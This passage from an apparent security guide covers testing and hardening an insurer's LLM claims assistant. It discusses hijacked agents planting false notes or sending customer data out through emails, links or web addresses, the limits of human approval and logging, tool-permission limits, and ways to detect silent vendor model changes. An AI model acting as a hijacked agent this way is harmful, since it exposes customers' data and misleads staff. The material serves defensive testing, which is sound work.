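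A person approving replies can stop an attack that the filter missed, but only if they check carefully and have the information to judge. If staff approve 200 replies a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, they will see a harmful one about once a week, after approving hundreds of good ones. By then they could easily be clicking "approve" out of habit. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning as one way that systems following its rule can fail, though it gives no figures.

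The insurer can measure this itself. It tells staff that tests will take place, then adds 60 invented claims with false notes to their normal queue over several weeks and blocks any payment on them. Suppose staff approve 15 of the 60. If they missed real false notes at the same 25% rate, the 4% rate would fall to 1% after approval. That only equals the pass mark, and both rates are uncertain, so approval alone wouldn't be enough.

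Two changes should make approval more effective. Staff should see the original document beside the agent's note, because a hijacked agent may write a convincing summary. The system should also require approval only for actions that could do real harm, so that requests are rare enough to get attention.

Logging helps the insurer notice an attack, work out which records the agent opened and decide whom to notify, but it doesn't prevent attacks. An attack can look like normal work in a log that shows only which records the agent opened, as with the attack on the Comet browser. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take. Each log entry should therefore include the claim the agent was working on, the text it had just read and the exact data it sent to the tool. Somebody also has to review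 the logs, or the system has to raise an alert when the record and the claim don't match.

### Changing the claims assistant

The insurer decides to keep the model but remove most of the permissions that attackers could misuse.

| Permission | New limit | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Look up customer records | Ordinary software finds the claim and gives the agent only that customer's record | Requests for any of the other 199 invented customers |
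| Send email | Only to the address on the claim, using fixed templates without outside images or links | Other recipients, hidden links and encoded data |
| Write notes | The agent can't record that a document has passed a check; the checking system does that | False notes, with staff reviewing them |
| Refer claims to the fraud team | Ordinary software applies the insurer's rules | Suspicious claims that also contain hidden instructions |

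The assistant still reads text from strangers, but with the limits on records and email, an attacker who hijacks it can no longer reach another customer's data. An attacker who forges a customer's email address gains little, because the reply goes to the address already on the claim. Templates also prevent the assistant from promising £4,000 in a reply.

Because of these limits, the insurer can test for theft by calling the tools directly, as a completely hijacked agent would, instead of making 3,000 attacks on the model. If the lookup tool rejects every request for another customer's record, including badly formed ones, the model's resistance to attack no longer matters for that route. The tester should still run a smaller number of attacks on the whole system, in case the agent has an unlisted route to the data.

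False notes remain the main risk. The agent can no longer invent a passed check, but it can still misread an invoice or leave out a warning sign. The insurer should repeat its 300 attempts at planting a note, then the test with staff. If the combined result still misses the pass mark, staff can enter the important details from the documents and leave the rest to the assistant. After all these changes, the insurer should also rerun its 100 ordinary claims to see whether the assistant is still worth having.

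### How a hosted model changes without notice

The insurer's results apply to the system it tested, and the vendor can change part of that system without telling anyone. It might retrain the model, compress it to save money, rewrite hidden instructions or adjust a filter. The model name used by the insurer's software may stay the same throughout. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that DeepSeek's name "deepseek-chat" pointed to a series of models over 19 months.

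One study examined nine developers that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a full list of which version each general name currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. One person scored the developers from public information, and a second checked the evidence.

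Using a dated version reduces the risk of surprises, but the buyer still relies on the vendor's word that nothing behind it has changed. The same model can also come with different safeguards on different hosts. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI models by default, and OpenAI's own service doesn't have that filter. The insurer should therefore treat moving a model to another host as a change of system.

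### Comparing samples of outputs

A buyer can't detect a change by asking one question twice, because a model's answers vary anyway. It has to compare many answers from two dates and check whether they differ more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out this method for language models. For the insurer, it would work as follows:

1. On the day of the security test, send 25 ordinary prompts to the model ten times each, at a fixed temperature above 0, and save the 250 answers.
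2. Later, send the same prompts with the same settings and save another 250 answers.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
4. Calculate the difference between the two samples:

difference = average match within the old sample + average match within the new sample − 2 × average match between the samples

5. Mix all 500 answers together, split them at random into two equal groups and recalculate the difference. Repeat this 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance produces.

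Suppose that, on average, two old answers match at 30 positions, two new answers also match at 30, and an old and a new answer match at only 24. The difference is 30 + 30 − (2 × 24), or 12. If only four of the 1,000 random splits give a difference of 12 or more, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had compressed or altered to mark their output. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected a median of 77.4% of changes. It detected a mild form of compression much less often.

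They then tested 31 services that hosted Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, comparing each with Meta's released weights. Eleven gave measurably different outputs. Each audit cost less than $1. The hosts have had two years to change their systems, so the count is weak evidence about those services today. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed, although the paper says he did the work in his role at Stanford.

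### Cheaper and more frequent checks

Newer methods make it practical to check every hour whether a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The method repeats this request, averages the logarithm of each token's probability and compares the averages from different times. The probabilities provide much more information than the chosen token does. In the paper's tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training.

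They compared it with the method from Gao and colleagues on deliberately small changes. The new method scored 0.915 and the older one 0.670, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the prices they used, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned the probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues also followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, all still unconfirmed. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable, and none affected the 19 OpenAI services. When the researchers asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details.

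If a vendor doesn't return probabilities, the insurer can look for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two next words, because a small change in the model can then change the answer. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes this approach and presents its own, which uses ordinary prompts and adds up evidence over time. Adding up evidence addresses the false alarms that accumulate in repeated testing. A weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise two or three a year even if the model never changed.

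An insurer that uses an open-weight model through a host can also run its own copy of the model and compare the answers. *DiFR* (2025) summarises a test that compares each answer from the host with about 100 from the customer's copy.

None of these methods shows whether a change made the model less secure. A harmless move to new chips can set off an alarm, and a vendor can loosen a filter without changing the answers to ordinary prompts. The insurer should therefore also send a small set of saved attacks to its test copy every week. If either check sets off an alarm, the insurer should ask the vendor what changed and run a larger security test without waiting for the reply.

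### When to test again

Abraham and Bucknall propose that vendors disclose or re-evaluate a system after its abilities shift, its behaviour drifts measurably, or a component such as a filter or tool changes. A buyer can use similar events to decide when to retest.

| Event | What the insurer should run |
|---|---|
| New model version | The full security test, with adaptive attacks and ordinary claims |
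| Unexplained alarm from the weekly checks | All saved attacks and ordinary claims, then the full test if results have worsened |
| New instructions, filter or host | All saved attacks, a short adaptive search and ordinary claims |
| New tool | Direct tests of the tool's limits, plus attacks with any new goals it makes possible |
| New data source | Attacks hidden in that source, with decoy records to reveal leaks |
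| Published attack on a similar system | The attack as published, then versions adapted to the assistant |
| Repair by the vendor | The original attack, repeated, and attacks that use other routes |
| Three months without a full test | The full test, with newly written attacks |

The last row guards against changes that nobody noticed. The three-month figure is a judgement, and the insurer can adjust it according to the possible harm.

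New tools need particular care because they can undo earlier protections. If a manager later adds web search to check the price of medical treatment, the assistant would read more text from strangers and could send out a customer's details by putting them in a web address. The email limits wouldn't stop this, so the insurer should test the new tool before connecting it to real records.

The insurer can require any change it controls to pass the test before release. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti (2026) calls this check a compatibility gate and recommends grouping tests by type of risk, for the same reason that the insurer reports a separate rate for each goal. The insurer should keep using the old version until the new one meets every pass mark. If the vendor withdraws the old version first, staff can handle claims without the assistant until the tests are finished.
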